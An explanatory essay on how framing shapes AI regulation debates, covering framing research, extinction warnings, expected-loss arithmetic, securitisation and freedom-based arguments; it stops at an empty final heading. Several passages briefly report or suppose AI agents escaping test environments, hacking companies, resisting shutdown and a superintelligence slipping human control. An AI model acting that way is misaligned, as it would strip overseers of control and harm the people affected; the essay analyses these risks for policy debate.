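# How Framings of Choice, Such as Survival Versus Freedom, Shape Debates on AI Regulation

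## What a framing is and how it can change a judgement

Framing means describing an issue so that some considerations, options or comparisons stand out more than others. Psychologists and sociologists began to study it in the 1970s, and political scientists now use it to explain why people's opinion of a policy can depend on how the policy is presented. Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while experts still disagree about what the technology will do, so much of the argument is about what kind of problem AI is.

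Suppose a law required companies to safety-test their most capable AI models before releasing them. A supporter might describe the law as protecting human survival, because a powerful enough system could escape its makers' control and a test might catch the danger early. An opponent might describe it as government control over who may build AI, because officials would write the tests and judge the results, and a company could not sell a model that failed. Both descriptions can be true of the same law, but a listener who has heard only the supporter will probably want to know whether the tests are strict enough, while one who has heard only the opponent will probably want to know who gave officials that power.

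### The policies themselves

People who fear for human survival mostly have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Proposals for dealing with it, and with less capable systems, run from outright prohibition to leaving companies alone:

- A ban makes it illegal to build or release a certain kind of system, with no end date.
- A pause stops the work for a set time, or until developers meet a stated condition.
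- Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model.
- Mandatory standards let anyone build, provided that the developer meets legal requirements such as testing or reporting.
- Liability lets developers go ahead and makes them pay for the harm they cause.
- Self-regulation leaves companies to write and enforce their own rules.

The testing law is a mandatory standard. It would become licensing if the company also needed an official's approval before each release. "Government control over who may build" describes that version much more fairly than one in which companies run the tests themselves and publish the results. A detail like this can determine whether a framing is slanted but true or simply mistaken, and slogans tend to leave such details out.

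### The same facts in different words

Equivalence framing means describing logically identical options in different words. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing was done. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the group chose Programme A.

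Another 155 students faced the same choice, but with the outcomes described as deaths instead of lives saved. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. This time only 22 percent chose the certain option. Yet A and C are the same programme, as are B and D, and all four leave 200 survivors on average. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

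Their explanation comes from prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and the wording helps to set that point. If the question is about saving lives, the starting point is 600 deaths and every survivor is a gain. If it is about deaths, the starting point is that everyone is alive. In both directions, each further life adds less to the feeling than the one before. A rough calculation with square roots standing in for that curve shows how the reversal comes about. Saving 200 people feels worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 feels worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure thing wins. Losing 400 people feels like −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like about −16.3, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also bends the probabilities, which this sketch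 ignores.)

Describing outcomes as gains or losses is only one way to reframe a choice. Tversky and Kahneman also report an unpublished study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein about a vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked the vaccine less when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains, although the reduction in risk was the same. An advocate of AI testing could similarly promise to cut the total danger from AI by some fraction or to eliminate one named danger, and the vaccine result suggests that people would prefer the second promise.

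People can also choose differently when they consider decisions together rather than separately. In another problem, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Of these, 73 percent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. Legislators who settle AI testing in one bill and research funding in another could make the same mistake, because nobody adds up the combined results for them.

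This carries over to politics less than the fame of the disease problem suggests. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman cite a review of 372 political framing experiments, only 10 percent of which used equivalence framing. Their own experiment is one of the few to use real public issues, and its result casts doubt on whether rewording a statistic can win support for a law.

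They surveyed 3,510 American adults in January 2020 about high school completion, drinking water, debris in fish and access to hospitals. Some respondents read only about a problem. For hospitals, they read either that 80 percent of Americans live close enough to one to get adequate emergency care or that 20 percent live too far away. Across the four issues, the negative wording raised anger from 3.06 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale and worry from 3.45 to 3.92. The priority that people wanted government to give the problem rose less, from 4.29 to 4.57, and most of that increase came from the question about fish. Other respondents also read about a policy to reduce the problem, such as a $10 billion-a-year plan that would either increase the share living close enough from 80 to 90 percent or decrease the share living too far away from 20 to 10 percent. Among these respondents, the wording made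 no detectable difference to support for the policy on any of the four issues.

If people react to AI in the same way, a report that one model in five fails its safety tests will worry them more than a report that four in five pass, but it will not increase their support for a testing law. This is an extrapolation, since none of the issues studied was AI. It still gives readers of any framing study a reason to distinguish alarm about a problem from support for a remedy.

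There is also a dispute about whether people who respond differently to equivalent wordings are making a mistake. Sahn and colleagues describe an "information leakage" account, in which the speaker's choice of words is a clue. Sports commentators talk about a good team's wins and a bad team's losses, so a listener who hears about losses can sensibly guess that the team is doing badly. An official who reports how many AI models failed, when they could have reported how many passed, may be hinting that the result is worse than usual. This guess can be reasonable but wrong. If one official reports failures and another reports passes from the same tests, one audience may conclude that the result is worse than usual and the other that it is better, and they can't both be right.

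### Stressing one consideration over another

The two descriptions of the testing law are an example of emphasis framing, which stresses one real consideration over another. Unlike "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 dead", they are not equivalent, because nobody could deduce "officials gain power" from "the law reduces the risk of catastrophe". Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Most framing in AI debates is of this kind. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested emphasis framing in an experiment, where people who read about AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box.

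The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use a simple model to show how emphasis could change a judgement. A person's attitude to a policy is the sum of the considerations that come to mind, each multiplied by its weight:

$$A = \sum_i v_i w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how good or bad the policy looks to the person on consideration $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that consideration counts, with the weights adding up to 1. Pure emphasis framing changes the weights $w_i$ but not the values $v_i$.

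Suppose that someone has three thoughts about the testing law and rates each one: it would help to prevent a catastrophe (+8), slow down useful products (−4) and empower officials (−6). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the weights can affect her judgement.

| Consideration | Value | Equal weights | Survival stressed | Official power stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | +8 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
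| Slowing products | −4 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Empowering officials | −6 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attitude to the law | | −0.7 | +2.8 | −2.8 |

With equal weights she is mildly against the law, at about −0.7. If talk of survival raises her weight on catastrophe to 0.6, the sum becomes 4.8 − 0.8 − 1.2, or +2.8, and she supports it. If talk of government control raises her weight on official power to 0.6, the sum becomes 1.6 − 0.8 − 3.6, or −2.8, and she opposes it more strongly. She has learned nothing new about the law in either case, and her view of its effects has not changed.

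A much smaller shift would be enough to change her judgement. If the two objections share the remaining weight equally, her attitude crosses zero when the weight on catastrophe rises from 0.33 to about 0.38 (5/13). In principle, therefore, people who hold strong considerations on both sides of a question should be easy to sway.

The same arithmetic limits what a framing can do, because a weighted average can never rise above its highest value or fall below its lowest. Suppose a man shares the woman's two objections but thinks that safety tests would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so he rates that consideration at 0. Emphasising survival can bring him up to indifference at most, so it cannot make him favour the law. A campaigner who wants his support has to go beyond framing and convince him that the tests work.

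The model is a way to keep track of values and weights, and people do not carry such numbers in their heads. A researcher who sees only the final attitude cannot infer the values and weights behind it. The main dispute about framing research starts from this problem.

### Framing, information, options and lies

Outside the laboratory, a message that stresses survival usually does several other things as well. For example, it may give new information. Suppose the woman in the example learns that independent laboratories, rather than officials, would run the tests. Her −6 for empowering officials might shrink to −3. With equal weights, this new information would move her attitude from −0.7 to about +0.3, so she would now lean towards the law. A pure change of emphasis could also have moved her to +0.3, by raising the weight on catastrophe from 0.33 to 0.41. Anyone who asked her only whether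 she supports the law would get the same answer in both cases.

Changing the available options is different again. If a legislature replaces a choice between testing and no rule with a choice between testing and a ban, an opponent of testing may pick it as the lesser evil while thinking no better of it than before. The menu has changed, and her opinion of each item on it may not have moved at all. (A speaker can also keep quiet about an option that remains open. That does count as framing, since it affects which options stand out.)

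A lie changes people's judgement by giving them a false belief. Someone who claims that the testing law would outlaw all AI research, when it covers only the most capable models, is doing more than stressing a real consideration. The claim may change opinion by appealing to the same values as honest information does, and a correction can answer it. A framing made of true statements is harder to answer because it contains no false sentence to correct.

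These distinctions are hard to maintain in an experiment. In the disease problem, both groups received the same facts, so the wording must have caused the difference in their choices. In a typical study of emphasis framing, one group reads about dangers and another reads about benefits, so the groups receive different content. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) argues that any difference in opinion may then simply mean that one message was more persuasive. The paper calls on communication scholars to drop the general word "framing" and name the specific type each time.

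Part of Cacciatore and colleagues' complaint is that framing gets confused with a different psychological effect, accessibility. A news story about a nuclear disarmament treaty should bring the treaty to mind for nearly everyone who reads it. They class this as accessibility and associate it with agenda-setting, in which heavy coverage makes an issue seem important. They think framing proper depends on applicability, meaning that a way of presenting a fact works only if it fits a pattern of ideas the reader already has. They trace much of the confusion to Robert Entman's influential 1993 definition, under which frames make some pieces of information more salient than others. Nearly any two messages differ in what they make salient, so nearly any effect of a message could count as a framing effect, and framing looks more powerful than it is.

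The political scientists Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus similarly argue that common research designs cannot distinguish framing from persuasion or from the effect of new information. *News framing and public opinion* (2012) reports an experiment with 1,537 participants in which a news story affected opinions both by changing how important people thought a belief was and by changing what they believed. The change in what they believed accounted for more of the effect. In the model's terms, the values changed as well as the weights. In *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, Slothuus found that the route depends on the audience, particularly on how politically aware people are and how strong their political values are. A message about AI could therefore change what some people believe, while for others it changes only how important an existing belief seems.

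A cleaner test of emphasis would give everyone the same arguments and facts about the testing law, and vary only which came first or took up the most space. Participants would report what they believed about the law's effects and how much each effect mattered to them. This test would be less realistic, since campaigners do not usually present their opponents' case before their own.

Some researchers do not consider the mixture a defect. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Psychology of Framing* that the field has no single good definition of a frame. But they consider framing an unavoidable part of communication, because any speaker has to choose what to include and how to put it, and they see framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information. Druckman also resists the view that framing effects prove citizens incompetent. In *Navigating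 a Diverse Paradigm*, McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022) want to revive research on framing effects rather than narrow it, and they offer experimenters an inventory of the components such studies use.

The critics seem right about the experiments, and their point matters for AI policy. Suppose the survival description persuades people because they had never heard that an AI system might escape its makers' control. Then the effect should weaken once most people have heard the claim, and opponents can respond with evidence about how likely such an escape is. If the description persuades people who already knew all this, that evidence will have much less effect, and opponents will have to convince them that something else about the law matters more.

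## Putting human survival at stake

Survival framing presents AI policy as a question of whether humanity survives uncontrolled superintelligence. Four public warnings between 2023 and 2026 helped bring it from the AI field into politics. The people who issued them agree much more about the danger than about what governments should do.

### What the warnings asked for

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions no law, institution or deadline, so the three company heads could sign it and continue developing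 AI, as they did. Its force comes from the comparison, because most readers already accept that governments may take drastic steps against a pandemic or a nuclear war and can infer that AI might call for something similar.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can choose a system's goals precisely or check what they are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have goals incompatible with human survival, and would kill everyone on purpose or as a side effect. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that shuts AI development down, and The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him calling anything less "a sad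 little consolation prize on the way to death". A law requiring safety tests would not satisfy him, since a company could pass the tests and continue towards superintelligence.

Researchers at MIRI have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and monitor any above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could legally train it again, although people could still use it. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also outlaw some research into better algorithms. These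 restrictions would last until researchers had worked out how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, released a much shorter proposal on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Almost 65,000 people signed that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

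The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Strictly speaking, it calls for a pause, because the prohibition would end when the two conditions were met. But developers cannot meet the second condition on their own, since the public could withhold its consent forever, and the statement does not name anyone to decide when either condition is met. Whether people see a safety requirement or a ban therefore depends on how soon, if ever, they expect both conditions to be met.

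The latest of the four warnings came from inside the industry. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI the goals its makers intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the probability above 10 percent within the next decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

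The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he did not think private companies should make that decision alone. He asked for a coordinated slowdown, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he thought a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. Both measures are much milder than Yudkowsky's treaty.

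His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, although others had said much the same before, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. It may have drawn more attention partly because of who wrote it. Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that only the largest firms can afford. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answers that he left before any of his equity vested and so has nothing to gain from a higher share price. That is a fair answer to the charge of marketing, but it does not apply to the colleagues who stayed, and he could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk.

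### The arithmetic of extinction

Hubinger could have said that humanity has a less than 90 percent chance of surviving AI for the next ten years. That is equivalent to the original statement, which emphasizes the deaths. But the case for acting on a 10 percent risk depends on the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, and not on the wording.

Suppose that a government is considering a ten-year pause in the development of more capable AI. The pause would halve whatever risk of extinction there is. It would also delay medicines that would have saved two million lives a year, or 20 million lives altogether. (These numbers are invented, but the world does have about 8.2 billion people.) If $p$ is the probability of extinction without the pause, then on average the pause saves more lives than it costs when

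$$p \times 0.5 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} > 20 \text{ million}$$

At a probability of 10 percent, the pause saves an expected 410 million lives, about twenty times as many as it loses. At 0.1 percent, it saves only 4.1 million and loses nearly five times as many. The break-even probability is about 0.49 percent, or one in 205.

That figure is low, which is why people who accept a risk of several percent have so little patience with talk of ordinary costs. However, it moves a long way if the other assumptions change:

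| Assumption | Probability of extinction at which the pause breaks even |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.49% |
| Future generations count too, making 100 times as many lives | 0.005% |
| The delay costs 500 million lives, not 20 million | 12% |
| The pause removes 1% of the risk, not half | 24% |

The bottom row gets too little attention. Public arguments are mostly about how likely extinction is, but a person who accepts Hubinger's estimate can still oppose a pause that would do little to reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore want a treaty. On their assumptions, a purely national pause might not be justified under this calculation.

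A stronger version of the argument gives survival absolute priority, so that no amount of ordinary loss can count against it. Scher and colleagues come close to this when they write that a "10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". But they support the claim by comparing AI with the nuclear industry, where governments already impose strict rules for risks hundreds of times less likely and with far fewer potential deaths. They also weigh survival against other losses, judging their treaty worthwhile despite its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI and some new openings for authoritarian governments.

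Giving survival absolute priority would mean giving no weight to anything else, except to break ties. This rule would apply at any probability, so a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would justify the same pause as a one-in-ten risk. It also gives no clear answer when both options carry a risk of extinction. If advanced AI would help to stop an engineered pandemic, a pause would lower one extinction risk and raise another, and the government would again have to compare probabilities. Yudkowsky doesn't need such a rule. He thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, and at a probability that high, ordinary weighing of risks and benefits already favours measures that require great sacrifices.

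The danger of extinction also changes which kinds of policy look sensible. Liability loses its purpose because nobody would be left to sue. Rules that improve through trial and error are little use against a mistake people can make only once. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars, new biological weapons and police-state oppression, terrible as those would be, but they do not expect it to recover from losing control to a superintelligence. A listener who accepts this distinction will tend to see a ban or a long pause as the serious option and self-regulation as part of the problem.

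### From a warning to emergency powers

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how talk of survival changes what a government may do. In the process they call securitisation, people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. They study how this happens and leave open whether the threat is real.

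This framing begins when a speaker declares that something will be destroyed unless someone acts. Speakers with authority are more likely to succeed, and they are often political leaders or officials who want more power. AI is an unusual case because many of the best-known speakers work or used to work at the companies they warn about, and are asking governments to restrain those companies.

The speaker also has to name what is under threat, which Buzan and colleagues call the referent object. In survival framing, it is all of humanity. Buzan and colleagues thought that speakers usually have more success with mid-sized groups such as nations, partly because a nation has rivals that strengthen its members' sense of unity. Humanity has no such rival, which may put people who warn about superintelligence at a disadvantage. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*,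 complains that executives and politicians talk of an "existential race with China" to resist any slowdown. These executives and politicians are also making a survival claim, but the threatened object is the United States and their remedy is to build faster.

Buzan and colleagues call declaring a threat a securitising move, which becomes securitisation if an audience accepts it. Critics say they don't explain well enough who the audience is. For AI, it might be voters, legislators or other governments, and the signs of acceptance are mixed. In the week Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, was urging countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" around AI safety. That November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.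 But Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recounts that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, using the key word of the survival warnings to describe a prize. Coxon's post drew 115 million views, which shows that it got attention but not that viewers agreed with it.

Finally, the audience has to tolerate measures it would reject in normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or limits on people's rights, though the government need not have taken them yet. By this standard, a safety-testing law that goes through a legislature in the usual way is ordinary politics, even if its supporters talk about extinction. Under the MIRI treaty, by contrast, intelligence agencies would hunt for hidden chips, scientists would lose the freedom to do certain research, and reluctant countries could face sanctions. Yudkowsky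 and Soares go further and say states should be ready to bomb an unmonitored data centre.

According to The Next Web, the White House invoked national security authority in June 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. This was an exceptional measure, but national security authority exists to protect a nation, so it looks more like securitisation on behalf of the United States than of humanity.

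Buzan and colleagues generally preferred issues to return to ordinary politics, because emergencies cut debate short and strengthen whoever holds the special powers. Their worry applies to AI even if the danger is real. Under the October 2025 proposal, for example, whoever decided whether scientists had reached a broad consensus would control a whole industry.

### Where the probabilities come from

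Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from past cases, because there are none. This is Daniel Castro's central objection in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a week after Coxon's resignation. He argues that extinction would require a long chain of events in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable, acquires goals that conflict with human interests, gains autonomy and resources, escapes detection and containment, and then overcomes every remaining obstacle.

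A chain of five steps can make an outcome very unlikely, but how unlikely depends on further guesses about the probability of each step. If each step has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 7.8 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, the probability is 0.24 percent. In the original example, the pause would easily be worthwhile at 7.8 percent but not at 0.24 percent. Castro's argument is a good reason to ask for evidence on each step, but it does not establish that the overall probability is small.

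Some of that evidence now exists. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This makes it harder to doubt that AI can become vastly more capable. Castro says researchers have demonstrated pieces of the chain in controlled settings. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political group that supports AI rules, points to recent cases of AI agents breaking out of supposedly secure environments and hacking into companies. None of these cases shows an AI system holding on to power against people determined to stop it, which is the part of the chain with the least evidence.

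*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes risks that people can already observe, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. The paper adds that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, has gone sixty years without empirical support. But for nearly all of that time no AI could do useful research, so the absence of an explosion is little evidence of what will happen once AI can.

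Castro also recalls scares that came to nothing, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

Campaigners usually take too little care with these estimates. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10 percent chance of extinction, but the figures they cite describe different events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction,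 assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower figure. Hubinger's estimate is one man's judgement, but it is more specific and more alarming than either, since it concerns the death of all humans within a decade.

Defenders can reply that a government that wants to save as many lives as possible, but rejects the pause in the example, is acting as if the risk were below 0.49 percent, even if no official ever states that figure. I think anyone who accepts the other assumptions has to accept this. But Castro disputes one of those assumptions, arguing that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for testing and securing AI systems, so a pause might not halve the risk and could even increase it.

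### Tyranny and cures in the same calculation

The arithmetic does not always favor caution. Hyams quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that such deaths are a form of murder. If superintelligence would prevent 50 million deaths a year, most of the world's total, then a ten-year delay would result in 500 million more deaths. The third row of the table shows this case, in which a pause would be the worse option at a 10 percent risk of extinction.

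It matters, then, how fast the cures would really come. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, observe that the slow part of medicine may be clinical trials and not the discovery of drugs. If so, ten years without more capable AI would delay cures by less than ten years, and much of Andreessen's cost would disappear. (Reformers could also use the time to make trials faster.)

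The calculation can also include the risk of permanent tyranny. At a 10 percent risk, the pause in the original example comes out ahead by 390 million lives, or about 4.8 percent of humanity. Suppose permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The gain would then disappear if enforcing the pause made tyranny 5 percentage points more likely. If tyranny were only half as bad, it would take an increase of about 10 points. People who fear that a global treaty would lead to world government are in effect arguing that the increase is at least this large. Scher and colleagues reply that AI without a treaty is the greater authoritarian danger, because it would help rulers with surveillance, propaganda and policing. Neither side can measure these probabilities any better than people can estimate the risk of extinction.

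### Whether superintelligence is the right subject

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the argument's premises are wrong, before any question of probability arises. In *The Myth of AGI*, he attacks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. He says that machines do not have a general intelligence, that people wrongly credit them with desires and an instinct for self-preservation, and that skill at calculation does not give a machine power over physical resources and institutions. He thinks the idea distorts governance by leading officials to prepare for a single all-powerful machine when they should be dealing with particular uses of computers. Sinha also thinks the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern, and blames utopian promises about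 AI as much as the panic.

Mueller's point about power is the strongest. To control the world, an AI system would need electricity, chips and human cooperation, and people who warn of extinction often do not explain how it would keep them. His point about desires is less convincing. An AI agent could resist being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it may be unable to finish its task once it is off. The dispute over general intelligence also matters less to the MIRI treaty than one might expect, because the treaty limits amounts of computing and officials would not have to decide what counts as AGI. However, the limits could also restrict harmless systems.

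Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society, but object to the responses people are asked to choose between. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. People in one corner expect superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck. They include many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The critics conclude that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

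The "missing quadrant" of the title is for people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves there. They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, with work on AI's goals as only one of many defences. In terms of the earlier example, these are other ways to lower the risk, which would leave less of it for a pause to remove.

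This exposes a false dilemma, since a person can expect great changes from AI without wanting either to stop it or to freeze society. It is less clear whether it answers the fear of extinction. Clinical trials slow down a company that needs approval to sell a drug, but they would not slow down an AI system that had escaped control and did not seek approval. Kapoor and colleagues also report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. This is evidence against rapid self-improvement now, but they plan to repeat the tests because the result may change.

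Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares think that much of this criticism misses the point. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book, insists that all that matters about the book is whether its claim is correct. This is a sound reply to the charge of alarmism, because showing that a description of danger frightens people, or that it suits a company's interests, does not refute it. But a government that fully accepted the claim would still have to choose a remedy. Coxon thought that a coordinated slowdown might help, while Yudkowsky regards anything short of a shutdown treaty as a consolation prize.

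## Putting freedom at stake, and the choice between freedom and survival

Freedom framing presents AI policy as a question of whether people stay free from control by the state, companies or machines. In the United States, the concern is mostly about state control, and the people who raise it are usually replying to a warning about AI. A new warning came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of more capable models so that safety work could catch up.

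### Building without permission

James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, answered Amodei in Blaze Media (2026). Czerniawski says Amodei may slow down if he likes but should not enlist governments to set the pace for everyone else, because Americans would lose their "freedom to build". He argues that large firms could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors, and that an international regime might import limits on speech that the US Constitution forbids. Czerniawski accepts that AI carries real risks. AI models have gotten onto the internet from badly configured test environments, but he thinks these incidents revealed specific faults for engineers to fix and did not justify governments slowing a whole industry.

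A column in the Idaho State Journal states the principle more generally. It opposes Congressman Ro Khanna's proposal for a federal AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may go on sale. The columnist accepts liability and criminal law, and wants government to punish people who use AI for fraud or hacking but otherwise leave the technology alone. The column rejects licensing partly because nobody can foresee what people will do with a new technology, and an agency that guesses wrong can hold back an entire industry, whereas a company would lose customers.

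This is a good argument when mistakes are small and people can correct them, but the column's history is poor. It claims that government made rules for drivers but never took control of the car itself, and that Apple developed the iPhone without asking officials. The United States has set safety standards for the design of cars since the late 1960s, and manufacturers cannot sell a new model without a certificate that it meets emissions limits. In 2007, Apple needed Federal Communications Commission approval for the first iPhone's radio equipment. Both industries kept innovating. However, these approvals cover a few measurable properties, and an agency deciding whether an AI model was "safe" would have much more discretion. Khanna's supporters would have a stronger case if they said what the agency would measure.

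Libertarians also fear that emergency powers outlast emergencies. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during wars and depressions and never quite shrink back to their former size. Congress, for example, passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent. The other two did not lapse until 2020. An expiry date in an AI law would therefore offer only limited protection. It might help more to grant powers that are useless for other purposes, such as a right to count the chips in a data centre without seeing what its customers type.

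### Freedom as a reason for rules

On the simplest view of freedom, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, so any testing law takes away some freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues instead that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power goes unused. On this view, a law that restrains such a power can make people freer overall. Most supporters of AI rules who appeal to freedom have something like this in mind, and the power they worry about may belong to a government, a company or a machine.

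Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in Persuasion. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for classified work. The contract restricted their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill people with no human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 and kept those restrictions. That autumn a new official decided they were too onerous and tried to renegotiate. When Anthropic held out on these two points, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies such as Huawei that it considers under Chinese control.

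Surveillance was a sticking point because of a gap in American law. The government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can often buy personal data from commercial vendors, and national security law does not count analysing that data as surveillance. For years the cost of analysts protected most people because, as Ball explains, no agency would pay someone to follow an ordinary family's movements. If AI agents gave an agency the equivalent of millions of analysts, following that family would cost almost nothing, and the same law would protect people much less.

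Mounk sympathises with Anthropic but sees no comfortable answer. He does not want a government to have these tools without limits, or a few private individuals to control technology on which national security depends. The courts have also disagreed with one another. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

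Anthropic's restrictions were a weak protection because the Pentagon could buy from another company. Congress could do more by requiring a warrant before any agency uses AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. This AI regulation would protect people from the state without making them rely on a company's conscience. People who think of regulation only as officials restraining inventors will overlook this option.

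### A danger that only surveillance could contain

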